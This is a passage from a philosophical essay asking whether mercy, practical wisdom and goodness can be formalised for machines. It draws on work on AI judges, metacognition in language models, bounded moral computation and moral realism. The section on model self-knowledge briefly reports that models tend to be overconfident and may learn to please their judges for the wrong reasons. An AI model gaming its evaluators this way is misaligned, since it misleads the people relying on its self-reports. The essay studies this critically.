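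Their argument builds on an idea from Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. A juror who knows they may one day be a defendant can look at the person in the dock and think, "There but for the grace of God go I." A machine cannot draw on that thought, because no court will ever send it to prison. They conclude that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They would keep some decisions for humans even if machines produced better results by every utilitarian measure. Brennan-Marquez has since returned to the subject in a lecture, and UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises its conclusion more cautiously: mercy will be "far harder to automate" than consistency or justice.

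Shared vulnerability probably helps people to be merciful, but mercy probably does not require it. Seneca addressed his book on mercy to the emperor Nero, whom no court in Rome could try. Anselm's puzzle assumes that God is merciful, and nobody can put God on trial. If these are even possible cases of mercy, someone can be merciful without being open to the same judgement. Human judges are often not open to it in practice either. For example, a wealthy judge of 60 is very unlikely ever to face trial for stealing food.

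How vulnerability would lead to leniency also matters. Forgiveness benefits players in the alternating game because they change roles on every turn. A juror who is lenient because he may need a lenient jury himself is likewise protecting his own interests. Someone who uses his own vulnerability to imagine what prison would be like for the defendant is closer to mercy. His leniency comes mostly from imagining the defendant's experience, so a judge who could do that without being at risk would have what mercy needs. Being at risk doesn't guarantee mercy, since a judge who grew up poor and never stole may have less patience with a poor thief.

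Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of what it achieves. Human judges may need to be open to judgement to govern democratically, but machines might achieve the same ends by other means. For example, if the danger is judges imposing penalties they would never accept for themselves, citizens could vote on the penalties and independent reviewers could check how the machine applied them.

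The reply is persuasive when the aim of mercy is a result, such as a lighter sentence for someone who is already suffering terribly. But part of mercy's value may lie in what it expresses. When the man in Duff's example drops his complaint, he also shows his bereaved friend that he cares more about him than about the betrayal. If he had set up a program to send complaints automatically, and it cancelled this one after finding a death notice, his friend would be spared the complaint but would learn nothing about how the man felt. A court that uses a machine might still express a community's compassion if citizens had designed the machine to show it, though the compassion would belong to the citizens.

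In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would base them on correlations, such as word patterns in legal texts, rather than on the reasons that a valid judgment needs. Such a system might learn that judges are lenient after lawyers use the word "remorse", and then grant leniency because the word appears.

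### When leniency becomes a rule

Suppose a parliament, moved by the suffering of dying prisoners, passes a law that releases every prisoner with less than six months to live. A prisoner who qualifies is now owed her release and can go to court if the governor refuses it. A governor who releases her is obeying the law. If anyone was merciful, it was the legislators. A program that applied the law would be in the same position as the governor.

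This suggests that any rule for mercy destroys it by turning it into an entitlement. The philosopher Claudia Card made the related point that an act hardly looks like mercy if the agent had to do it anyway. If they are right, there could be no computable procedure for mercy, because any leniency it produced would be owed.

A rule can make leniency predictable without obliging anyone to show it, and even an obligation to be lenient need not give the recipient a right to leniency. A judge who has always spared dying prisoners is predictable, and someone could program her rule into a computer. But unless the law requires her to follow that rule, a prisoner she refuses to spare has no legal claim against her. Tasioulas argues that a judge often has a duty to be merciful, since only a duty could justify departing from her duty to do justice. He still doubts that offenders have a right to mercy,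 and suggests that they have a right to present a case for it. Similarly, people often believe that they ought to give to the poor but that no particular poor person can demand their money.

Mercy can therefore follow a rule and remain mercy, as long as the rule guides the person with power and gives the offender no claim to leniency. This condition is easier to meet in private life than in court. Duff holds that if a judge has good reason to be merciful to one offender, another who deserves the same punishment cannot complain of unfairness when she refuses him. That is easier to accept if their circumstances differ. If both are dying of the same disease, the second will ask why he should stay in prison because his case went to a sterner judge. Tasioulas responds to this complaint by recommending legal rules about mercy where justice and compassion leave the answer open, though he warns that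 such rules may force judges to act against their own moral character. Mercy becomes more like an entitlement as courts do more to satisfy such complaints.

Publishing the rule also gives prisoners a strong reason to fake repentance if it takes two years off a sentence. Few could fake a terminal illness, but anyone can claim to have repented. Generous tit-for-tat deals with this danger by never forgiving more often than is safe. In Tasioulas's account, merciful people sometimes risk being deceived because they hope that the offender can change. A program could take the same risk if its designers allowed it to lose by forgiving, but they could then no longer defend its leniency as a strategy that leaves it better off.

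## Wisdom as control over one's own strategies

The anger equation needs a target, the coupled agent needs a weight for its partner, and the sentencing rule needs a rate for trading justice against compassion. Choosing these numbers well takes practical wisdom, so anyone who hopes to formalise virtue has to say what wisdom is and whether a machine could have it. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), a group of psychologists and computer scientists, describe wisdom in *Imagining and building wise machines* as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve, plus strategies for managing those strategies. Psychologists call managing one's own thinking metacognition, and on this account a wise person regulates her thinking somewhat as a gentle person regulates his anger.

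### Problems that analysis cannot solve

"If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom," Johnson and colleagues write. Their 2025 revision lists seven ways in which real problems differ from textbook ones:

1. Incommensurable values: the values at stake share no scale. Willa, whose children are fighting over money, has to weigh a fair settlement against their relationship.
2. Transformative choices: the decision changes what the person wants, as becoming a parent may do.
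3. Radical uncertainty: nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them sensible probabilities. Ron, a political consultant, faces this before an election.
4. Chaos: tiny differences at the start lead to very different results, as in the weather.
5. Non-stationarity: the situation keeps changing, so what people learned about it last year may mislead them now.
6. Unfamiliarity: the case is far outside anyone's experience.
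7. Computational explosion: there is a best answer, but finding it would take too long.

Computer scientists usually use "intractable" only for the seventh kind. A faster computer would help little with most of the other kinds, because their difficulty lies in the goals or in what anyone can know.

People deal with such problems by using rules of thumb, telling themselves stories about how events might unfold, and applying formal tools such as risk scores. A rule of thumb can beat a full analysis when data are scarce, because an elaborate model may fit noise in the data. But these strategies often conflict, just as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are opposite advice, each good in some situations. Johnson and colleagues therefore add three control processes. Input seeking obtains the information a strategy needs, conflict resolution chooses between conflicting strategies,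 and outcome monitoring checks whether the result makes sense and reopens the question if it does not.

Their example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, shows how the processes work together. She meets a patient whose symptoms she does not understand, and recognises that her usual methods may not fit. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history (input seeking). Now "trust your judgment" conflicts with "trust knowledgeable experts", so she considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes her colleague's knowledge less useful. Finding nothing, she adopts his view. If he then proposed a drug that her scans showed to be dangerous, outcome monitoring should make her reconsider.

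Suppose Daphne is right in 95 per cent of familiar cases but only 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones like this, and her colleague is right in 75 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. If she relies on her general record, she will trust herself and be wrong in 40 per cent of unfamiliar cases. If she recognises that a case is unfamiliar, she will trust him and be wrong in 25 per cent. Her humility reduces her errors by giving her a more accurate estimate of her own reliability, without adding to her medical knowledge.

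### Whether AI models know what they know

Researchers can test for this kind of self-knowledge in language models by asking the models how confident they are in their answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Sensitivity means that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gets 80 questions out of 100 right and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, so its confidence reports can't be used to identify which 20 questions to pass to somebody else.

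When researchers ask models to state their confidence in words or numbers, the models are mostly overconfident. This may be partly because the systems that score answers during training tend to favour confident ones. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026) tested ten models on five sets of questions and at first found almost no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy. Further training improved the match substantially. *Metacognition in LLMs* (July 2026), a survey, reports that long chains of reasoning can improve a model's answers but make it worse at telling which are right. It also reports that models express uncertainty more accurately when training rewards accurate self-assessment.

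A model might improve on such tests just by learning which questions are hard for everyone. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026) reports that a model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicts another model's performance about as well as it predicts the model's own. Knowing that a case is hard for doctors in general would not help Daphne decide whether to trust herself or her colleague. Similarly, an engineer who sends each question to whichever model is most confident may gain little if the models' confidence reflects only how hard the question is.

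These tests measure a small part of wisdom, since they need questions with known answers, and nobody knows the right answer for Willa's family. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for example, has 453 self-evaluation questions and scores a model's reported confidence separately from whether its answer was correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving models detailed social dilemmas and having people score the reasoning. They also point out that developers usually train models on their outputs, so a model may learn to please a judge for the wrong reasons. They would first train it to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act humbly.

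### What limited computation implies

An agent that knew its own limits perfectly would still have to decide what to do within them. The salad problem that Stenseke describes becomes much harder when the choices are actions, because their order may matter. For example, apologising before repaying a debt can have a different effect from apologising afterwards. The table shows how many plans an agent would have to compare if it could foresee every result and use each action at most once.

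| Available actions | Plans if order does not matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

The problem is harder for real agents because they cannot foresee every result. Working out probable causes and effects is intractable in general, and so are many approximations. Finding a stable arrangement that is also morally attractive is intractable when several people respond to one another. If an agent sees only part of its surroundings and its plans have no time limit, no procedure can find the best plan in every case. Most of the intractability results assume that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The last result does not depend on that assumption.

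Learning can reduce the work at the moment of choice, because an agent that has found a good response to a kind of situation can reuse it almost at once. But Stenseke explains why no method of learning works everywhere. A program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy faces eight possible sequences. Whatever method it uses, it gets every day right in one sequence, two days right in three, one day right in three, and none right in one. On average, it does no better than a coin toss. To do better, it needs some assumption about which sequences are likely. A moral learner also needs assumptions about which cases are alike, and somebody has to justify them.

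Stenseke draws a "Moral Tractability Thesis" from these results. It holds, among other things, that a theory meant to guide action should require only what agents can compute. The thesis also helps in judging blame, since a nurse who neglects one of ten patients during an emergency may have lacked time rather than kindness. But it does not show that an ideal is false because nobody can reach it. People can still use an unreachable ideal to judge which of two attainable actions is better.

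### Breadth, depth and virtue as a saving

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, ask how an agent should divide a limited amount of computation. They represent a moral situation as a network whose nodes are people or groups and whose links are the direct influences between them. Breadth, b, is the number of nodes plus the number of links that the agent represents. Depth, H, is the number of steps ahead that it follows the consequences. In their simplest model, an agent with a budget B must satisfy

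αb + βbH^p ≤ B.

Here α is the computational effort of representing each node or link, β is the effort of following it forward, and p, which is at least 1, controls how fast that effort rises with depth.

Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 120. Three relatives who all affect one another make 3 nodes and 3 links, so b is 6 and the agent can look 19 steps ahead. Five relatives make 5 nodes and 10 links, so the agent can look 7 steps ahead. Ten make 10 nodes and 45 links, and the agent can look only one step ahead. Taking more people into account greatly reduces how far ahead the agent can look, because the number of links grows faster than the number of people.

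Kanwal and colleagues illustrate both limits with an imaginary online network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation at once but cause resentment, which spreads slowly. The table gives the value of each choice, and values closer to zero are better.

| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
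|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector and loses about 0.32 in the long run. One who groups the connector with the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead he looks, because he has to treat all three alike. Grouping the five people into extremists, connector and moderates would simplify the problem and keep the better choice available. The researchers chose how much resentment sanctions cause, so the figures are no guide to running a real website, but the example shows that someone with the right values can act badly by simplifying in the wrong way.

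On this view, ethical theories are different ways of allocating the computational budget. Utilitarians, who want the most total welfare, use it for breadth, while contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably object to an action, use it for depth. Virtue ethics has a depth of zero because a virtuous agent has a learned policy that leads straight from a situation to an action, and it did the heavy computation while learning.

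This partly explains virtue. In Ney's example, the braver woman jumps in at once to save a drowning child, and she would be less helpful if she first worked out the consequences. But the description fits vice equally well, since a practised bully also humiliates people without stopping to think. A disposition that saves deliberation is useful to have whether it is morally good or bad. The description also leaves out the deliberation that Aristotle expected of good people. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that their sketches of ethical theories are caricatures.

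A better counterpart to practical wisdom in their model is the rule that sets how much breadth and depth to use in each situation. A wise person doesn't deliberate about whether to save a drowning child, but she may spend several weeks deciding whether to move her father into a care home. This is close to what Johnson and colleagues mean by managing one's strategies. But the cost formula leaves out the work of choosing how to divide the budget, which also needs resources.

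### Who controls the controller

The regress that Groff and Symons raise against trained machines may also apply to this account, since a strategy for choosing strategies seems to need another strategy to choose it. One reply is that further thought soon takes more time than it saves. A minute spent choosing a method might save ten minutes of work, but another minute spent deciding how to choose the method might save only a few seconds.

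The agent cannot recalculate that saving each time without restarting the regress. But evolution, training or a designer can equip the agent in advance with a top-level process that works well enough on average, just as a thermostat can be built to take the temperature without a second thermostat to control when it does so. Johnson and colleagues suspect that human metacognition is mostly inherited and built into the brain, while people learn most of their rules of thumb from experience.

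This stops the regress but leaves the top level unsupervised. A man whose deepest habit is to trust confident people will probably ask a confident person whether the habit is sound. Other people can partly make up for this, as when a colleague tells Daphne that she has become too sure of herself, though she still has to recognise good criticism. At the top level, the wise person responds directly to what matters, much as McDowell said, without consulting a further strategy. The account explains how this ability can direct many simpler methods, but does not replace the ability with those methods.

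### Values with no common scale

Willa's problem is hard for a feedback controller because she has two aims, fairness and closeness between her children, and progress on one may set back the other. Suppose she could score three settlements out of 10 for each aim: A gets 8 for fairness and 4 for closeness, B gets 5 and 8, and C gets 4 and 7. She can reject C because B is better on both. B beats A by 13 to 12 if the two aims count equally, but A wins by 20 to 18 if fairness counts double.

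If the values are incommensurable, as Tasioulas thinks justice and mercy sometimes are, neither set of weights is correct. An extra £50 for the child who would otherwise lose out would break an exact tie, but it may leave Willa just as torn.

In the journal version, published in February 2026, Johnson and colleagues say that wise reasoning about such problems aims at the clearest possible view of the situation rather than a single correct answer. A program could do much of this. It could gather each child's view, discard settlements like C, check for unacceptable results such as one child exploiting the other, and then pick one of the remaining settlements. It could not measure how far its choice falls short of the best settlement, because there isn't one. Kanwal and colleagues measure moral failure by that shortfall, assuming that each outcome's value is a single number. Incommensurable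 values therefore rule out their standard of success for cases like Willa's, but they don't rule out computation.

Transformative choices cause a different problem for a controller, because the action changes the goal by which it is judged. A couple deciding whether to have a child could judge the result by what they want now or by what they would want as parents. Judging only by later wants is risky, since an agent that can change its own wants could make any outcome a success by coming to like it. But if only present wants counted, people could never learn that they had wanted the wrong things. Johnson and colleagues identify the clash between present and future values, but give no rule for resolving it.

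### Seeing what is relevant

Before Daphne can choose between strategies, she has to notice which facts bear on the case. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) argues that this noticing is not a computation. In its account, an algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the objects, the possible actions and the goal, while living things have to cope with a "large world" of ambiguous cues and problems nobody has defined for them.

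Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why no algorithm could fully bridge the two. Nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter. A patient's socks are usually irrelevant, but deep marks from them may reveal swollen ankles, a sign of heart failure. Relevant features also share no common property that a program could look for in every situation. Rules of thumb don't solve this, because one has to know what kind of situation one is in before picking a rule. And if a program searches for the relevant features, it must first decide where to search, which is the same problem again. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms avoid this problem because they must keep themselves alive, so things matter to them from the start. This is close to the organisational account of function, on which only self-maintaining systems have functions of their own.

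Their reasons count strongly against a universal theory of relevance, one that would work in any possible world. The result about sunny and rainy days also counts against it. But organisms don't pick out what matters in every possible world either. Daphne notices swollen ankles because of her training and misses a great deal that a plumber would see. A program also only needs to pick out what matters in the situations it is likely to meet. And the regress, like the one Groff and Symons raise, is as much a problem for brains as for programs. Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. But that proof does not show that living things can do what formal systems cannot.

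They concede that a program might mimic the recognition of relevance, though never capture it entirely. Their argument therefore mainly concerns the identity claim and leaves room for models that describe much of what wise people notice. But a machine that relies on such imitation may fail in an unfamiliar case. *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* (Karlan and Allen, 2022) describes such a failure. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle, away from any marked crossing. The software made several attempts to classify her but never identified her as a pedestrian, and it took no action to avoid her.

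The car only needed to recognise that something was in the road. A monitor that braked whenever the classifications kept changing might have saved her, and its designers would not have needed to list everything that can appear on a road. They would have needed to see beforehand that changing classifications were a warning sign, so some of the recognition would have been theirs. Being alive did not guarantee recognising the danger either, since the employee who was supposed to supervise the car had mostly been looking at her phone.

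### Wisdom and cleverness

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to find and carry out the means to whatever goal one has. He considers cleverness admirable when the goal is good and villainous when it is bad. A wise person has to be clever but also has to aim at the right things, so Aristotle concludes that nobody can be wise without being good.

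A swindler might sell worthless investments to retired teachers. He realises that he does not understand teachers' pensions, so he consults an accomplice who does. He imagines how the offer will look to a cautious widow. When the strategies "close the sale quickly" and "build trust first" conflict, he works out which suits her. He notices that her daughter is asking awkward questions, concludes that his plan is failing, and leaves town. He has sought inputs, resolved a conflict and monitored the outcome, and he is as humble about his own knowledge as Daphne. Because his mistakes could send him to prison, his confidence may be better calibrated than hers.

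Johnson and colleagues' list of skills includes viewpoint balancing, which they define as recognising and integrating conflicting interests. He does this expertly if integrating the widow's interests means allowing for them in a plan. The skill excludes him only if integrating them means treating them as reasons to protect her, but then the definition already contains the concern for others that needed explaining.

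In the journal version, Johnson and colleagues concede that metacognition "does not exhaust" wisdom, and that most psychological models also make concern for others and the common good central. As a possible explanation of how metacognition and this concern are linked, they suggest that looking after the common good may be the most effective policy, even for a selfish person, when people deal repeatedly with the same partners or have a reputation to protect. This works for a village shopkeeper, but it gives a swindler no reason to be honest if he can move to another town under another name. Similarly, the rewards of cooperation give a judge no reason to be merciful to a prisoner she will never meet again.

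The 2025 revision also cites evidence that people with wise metacognition tend to care more about the common good. This tendency is encouraging, but it allows for exceptions and does not show which causes which. Self-scrutiny may make people kinder, or kind people may have more reason to ask what they have overlooked. Either way, the link may not hold in a machine, which would acquire its self-monitoring differently.

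Karlan and Allen accept the gap more openly. They define practical wisdom as broad understanding and awareness of one's own limits, and take no position on how much morality it must include. The philosopher Jason Swartwood objects to this kind of research because, he argues, nobody can measure the parts of an ability without knowing what would count as success in using it. Karlan and Allen reply that wisdom is nothing more than the parts that psychologists measure. That makes wisdom easier to study, but if those parts are broad understanding and self-awareness, a swindler can have them all and so count as wise.

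Extending the swindler's self-monitoring to his goals, as a defender of the metacognitive account might propose, would not necessarily change them. He could ask whether fraud is giving him the life he wants, find that it is, and carry on. To reach a different answer, he would have to count the widow's ruin as a failure of his plan, and skill at detecting failures does not determine what counts as one. A designer could make a machine count such harm as a failure, for example by adding the predicted condition of other people to what it monitors, as in the repaired version of the coupled agent. The machine would then differ from the swindler in the right way, but the difference would come from the added concern. The metacognitive account therefore explains how a good person can pursue good aims intelligently, but having good aims remains a separate requirement.

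Johnson and colleagues leave open whether someone could use a wise machine for malicious ends. Someone could if the machine's wisdom consisted only of self-monitoring, because knowing when to doubt its own judgement would be as useful to a machine committing fraud as to one practising medicine.

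## Whether a stable pattern can show what is good

The swindler monitors his own thinking just as well as Daphne monitors hers, so self-regulation does not distinguish them. Someone who hopes to justify virtue formally can look for the difference in a larger pattern. Fraud uses up the trust it depends on, whereas honesty, friendship and good medical care tend to sustain one another. Perhaps the second pattern is good because it can last.

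Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) and Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) give the idea its best support, though neither philosopher holds that stability alone makes anything good. Both are moral realists, who think moral claims can be true whatever anyone believes about them. They also think moral facts are natural facts that people can learn about by observation.

### Goods that sustain one another

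Boyd starts with concepts such as health. Sound sleep, strength and resistance to infection often occur together, because each helps maintain the others and the body has mechanisms that maintain them all. He calls such a group a homeostatic property cluster. Doctors have to discover what belongs in the cluster. Nobody can list features that all healthy people have and all others lack, and some cases remain borderline however much doctors learn.

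He proposes that moral goodness is a cluster of this kind. Its members satisfy important human needs, which probably include love and friendship, cooperative work, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another. Mutual respect, democracy, education and rules of courtesy also help hold them together. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens what holds them together.

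In a neighbourhood choir, for example, singing together gives members art and cooperative work, and some become friends. Friends are more likely to turn up in winter, which keeps the choir going. If rehearsals took up every evening, members would lose time for their families and begin to leave, so a custom of finishing by nine protects the singing as well as friendships and family time. Boyd compares moral practice to designing cars, where economy, comfort and performance conflict at the extremes. Good designers keep them in balance and look for improvements that allow more of each.

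On this view, history provides moral experiments. Boyd argues that until the first limited democracies existed, people could not have understood how democracy supports other goods or seen the full moral peculiarity of slavery. He admits that his account relies on optimistic claims about human potential and aims to show only that moral realism is defensible.

The optimism is needed because evils can form clusters too. In a poor dictatorship, fear stops people from organising, illiteracy stops them from learning how others live, and poverty makes them depend on officials. Each evil helps to maintain the others, perhaps for longer than any choir lasts. Boyd's theory does not count this cluster as good, because the cluster leaves human needs unmet. Stability still matters in his theory because it preserves things that are already good, so a policy that secures one good by wrecking the rest is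 bad.

### Wants that learn from interests

Railton describes how feedback could teach people what is good for them. He roughly defines a person's objective interests as what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to seek. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so it is in his interest to drink clear fluids instead. He drinks milk and feels worse. Later he happens to buy 7-Up because the name is familiar, and he recovers. After several such trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, although he may never learn why they help.

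Lonnie's discomfort works like the error signal in a controller, and it depends on his real condition, regardless of what he believes about milk. As Railton stresses, the process can fail, and people may never discover some of their deepest interests.

He thinks societies can learn in a similar way. He equates what is morally right with what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. When a society discounts a group's interests, the group has a potential for unrest, even if all its members believe the society is just. Unrest pressures others to take those interests into account, as in rebellions against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote and collective bargaining.

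This feedback depends on power as well as need. Suppose two groups each need 100 units of water and have only 100 between them. Each group's pressure for a larger share is its shortfall multiplied by its power to cause trouble. If the strong group has a power of 4 and the weak group a power of 1, the pressures balance when the strong group has 80 units:

4 × (100 − 80) = 1 × (100 − 20) = 80.

The division is stable. If the strong group took 90, its pressure would fall to 40 and the weak group's would rise to 90, pushing the strong group's share back towards 80. But the groups' needs are equal, so counting those needs equally would give each group 50.

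Railton recognises the problem, noting that children and future generations cannot mobilise for themselves and that plantation slavery in the New World lasted for hundreds of years. He can still condemn the 80–20 division, because he defines rightness by equal concern and treats unrest only as a sign that something is wrong. He compares moral explanations to saying that a roof collapsed because its rafters ought to have been thicker. The collapse is evidence of bad building because builders want roofs to stand. Similarly, a revolt is evidence of injustice only for someone who already accepts that the rebels' interests count. Railton grants that a knave could ask, "But what is that to me?" even while agreeing that his conduct was unjust.

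### The question that stays open

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore argued against defining goodness in natural terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, he held that someone can agree that an act has any given natural property, such as doing the most for human welfare, and still ask whether the act is good. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can seriously ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that no natural property is what "good" means. *Function, Fitness, Flourishing* (Bloomfield, 2023) recounts that one of his targets was Herbert Spencer, who equated "better" with "more evolved". The same argument applies to "stable", since someone can agree that a tyranny is stable and still ask whether it is good.

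Naturalists reply that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Someone in 1700 could have known what "water" meant and still asked whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness might likewise be identical to Boyd's cluster.

The reply works against Moore's argument about meaning, but it also means that anyone who says goodness is stability must support that claim with evidence. Chemists identified water with H₂O because this explained how water behaves. Similarly, identifying goodness with stability would have to fit most of what people already know about goodness, and stable tyrannies are strong evidence that it doesn't. Boyd's cluster fits much better because it includes human needs.

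### Moral Twin Earth

The comparison with water also needs an explanation of how "good" comes to refer to one natural property and not another. Boyd answers that the property regulates how people use the word, through causes that tend to make their beliefs about the property more accurate.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam makes this plausible for "water". He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word seems to refer to XYZ and ours to H₂O. A visitor from Earth who says "water is H₂O" and a local who says "water is not H₂O" can therefore both be right.

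In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) use a moral version of the Twin Earth thought experiment that they had devised a few years earlier. In this version, people's use of "good" on Earth has settled on whatever produces the most happiness, while on Moral Twin Earth it has settled on acts that people could will everyone to perform. Both peoples use the word to praise, blame and decide what to do. A visitor from Earth says it would be good for a surgeon to kill one innocent patient to save five, and her host on Moral Twin Earth says it would not. If "good" worked like "water", each would be right about a different property and they would not be disagreeing. But they surely do disagree, so "good" does not seem to work that way.

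Horgan and Timmons think the same thing happens on Earth. Putnam believed in public spending on schools and welfare, while his colleague Robert Nozick thought such spending violated people's rights. Both had thought hard about the question, and more thought seemed unlikely to make them agree. It would be very odd to conclude that they were talking about different things.

In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen replies that critics overlook Boyd's condition about accuracy. If further inquiry would lead both planets to the same view, they were probably already talking about the same property. If they would never agree, even without bias, then at least one planet's beliefs or methods are leading it away from the truth about goodness, so it is no longer obvious that both peoples mean the same thing by "good". Other naturalists question whether two people must be talking about the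 same property to disagree.

Väyrynen's reply defends Boyd's theory of reference well, but it does not support the justifying claim. If the planets' inhabitants never agree, the moral practice on each planet may still be perfectly stable, so stability cannot show which practice is mistaken.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that the practical problem would remain even if philosophers settled every question about words. Suppose the visitor knows everything she ought to do and everything she "ought-twin" to do, meaning what the standard on the other planet requires. She ought to kill the one patient but ought-twin not to, so she still has to decide which standard to follow. Clarke-Doane argues that she can't decide by saying that "ought" is the word for what settles such decisions, because her host can say the same of "ought-twin". In his view, only a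 commitment can end the deliberation, and a commitment is not a further piece of knowledge.

### Stable cruelty

Game theory makes the difficulty worse, because repeated games have a huge number of equilibria. The folk theorem is roughly that, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any possible pattern of average payoffs that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to.

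In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round. Suppose Bob always cooperates, while Ann alternates between cooperating and defecting. Ann averages 4 per round and Bob averages 1.5. If either breaks this pattern, both defect in every later round. Suppose also that each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The best time for Bob to break the pattern is when Ann is due to cooperate. He would then get 5 in that round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14, but keeping to the pattern would give him about 15.8. Ann would lose even more by breaking it, so her exploitation of Bob is an equilibrium, just as fair cooperation is.

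Punishment has the same effect in larger groups. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1992) showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, provided that people also punish those who fail to punish. (Robert Boyd is an anthropologist, not the philosopher of the homeostatic cluster.) Imagine a village where families must shun any daughter who marries without permission. A family loses 2 units of happiness by shunning her and 5 by keeping in touch, because the neighbours then shun the family, along with any neighbour who refuses to join in. Each family does better by obeying, even if every family would like the custom to end.

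The calculation compares 2 with 5 and leaves out what happens to the daughter. A custom of feeding orphans, with the same costs and penalties, would be equally stable. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, finds that a stable equilibrium can support altruism, but can also support norms that leave both individuals and their group worse off. In the model in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms*, norms evolve because they are costly to the individual, whether or not they help anyone. Harmful norms are therefore as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, and the paper gives honour killing as an example. This result follows from the model's assumptions, not from a count of actual customs. But *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* points out that punishment, which sustains cooperation in many economic experiments, also enforces norms of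 sexual purity in some cultures.

Robustness helps to predict which patterns will last, but it does not show which are good. A defender can argue that some equilibria are much more robust than others, and that forgiving strategies do well by this measure. However, in the simulations that favoured Forgiver when helping brought large benefits, the unforgiving strategy Grim did best when the benefits were small. If robustness made a strategy good, never forgiving would be a virtue wherever help was worth little.

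### Two controllers with opposite targets

Two simple controllers illustrate why no measure of regulation alone can show what is good. A nurse and a torturer each control a prisoner's pain, p, on a scale from 0 to 10. Both follow the anger equation, with pain in place of anger, and halve the distance between p and their target at each step. The nurse's target is 1 and the torturer's is 9. Each prisoner's pain starts at 5.

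| Step | Pain under the nurse | Pain under the torturer | Distance from target, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

The last column is the same for the torturer and the nurse, so they are equally fast, accurate and stable. Measuring comfort as 10 − p turns the torturer's equation into the nurse's, with a target of 1 for comfort. Any test that measures only how well a system keeps to its target must therefore give both the same result. Telling them apart requires knowing that p stands for pain and that pain is bad for the prisoner.

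In practice, torture is harder to sustain than nursing. Prisoners resist torture and cooperate with nurses, so a torturer needs locks and guards. Richard Boyd and Railton both rely on such differences, and they are right that cruelty often provokes resistance. But a drug that stopped prisoners from resisting would make the torturer's work more stable without making it morally better.

### Ethics from free energy

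Some recent proposals try to derive good conduct from the dynamics of a system, so that people need to specify less of it. *NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) presents a design for artificial agents whose ethical behaviour is supposed to emerge as they minimise "expected free energy". The term comes from active inference, a theory that agents constantly predict what they will observe and act to reduce their surprise. Expected free energy combines the risk of future outcomes the agent does not prefer with its uncertainty about the state of the world.

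NAEL agents minimise a total for everyone:

G = E[F₁] + E[F₂] + … + E[Fₙ] + F(env).

Each E[F] is one agent's expected free energy, and F(env) stands for uncertainty about the environment. A separate part of the program uses formal logic to represent duties, other agents' points of view and degrees of belief. This part rules out forbidden actions before the agent compares the totals.

In Lerma and Peñaloza's example, an agent divides water among two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. One plan gives 70 per cent to one community, 30 per cent to the other and none to the sanctuary. Another gives each community 40 per cent and the sanctuary 20. Lerma and Peñaloza suggest that the second plan may have the lower total in the long run because it protects the ecosystem, but they do not calculate either total.

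The result would depend on a function, C, that states which outcomes the agent prefers. In a standard form of the theory, the risk of a plan is

risk = Σ q(o) ln(q(o)/c(o)),

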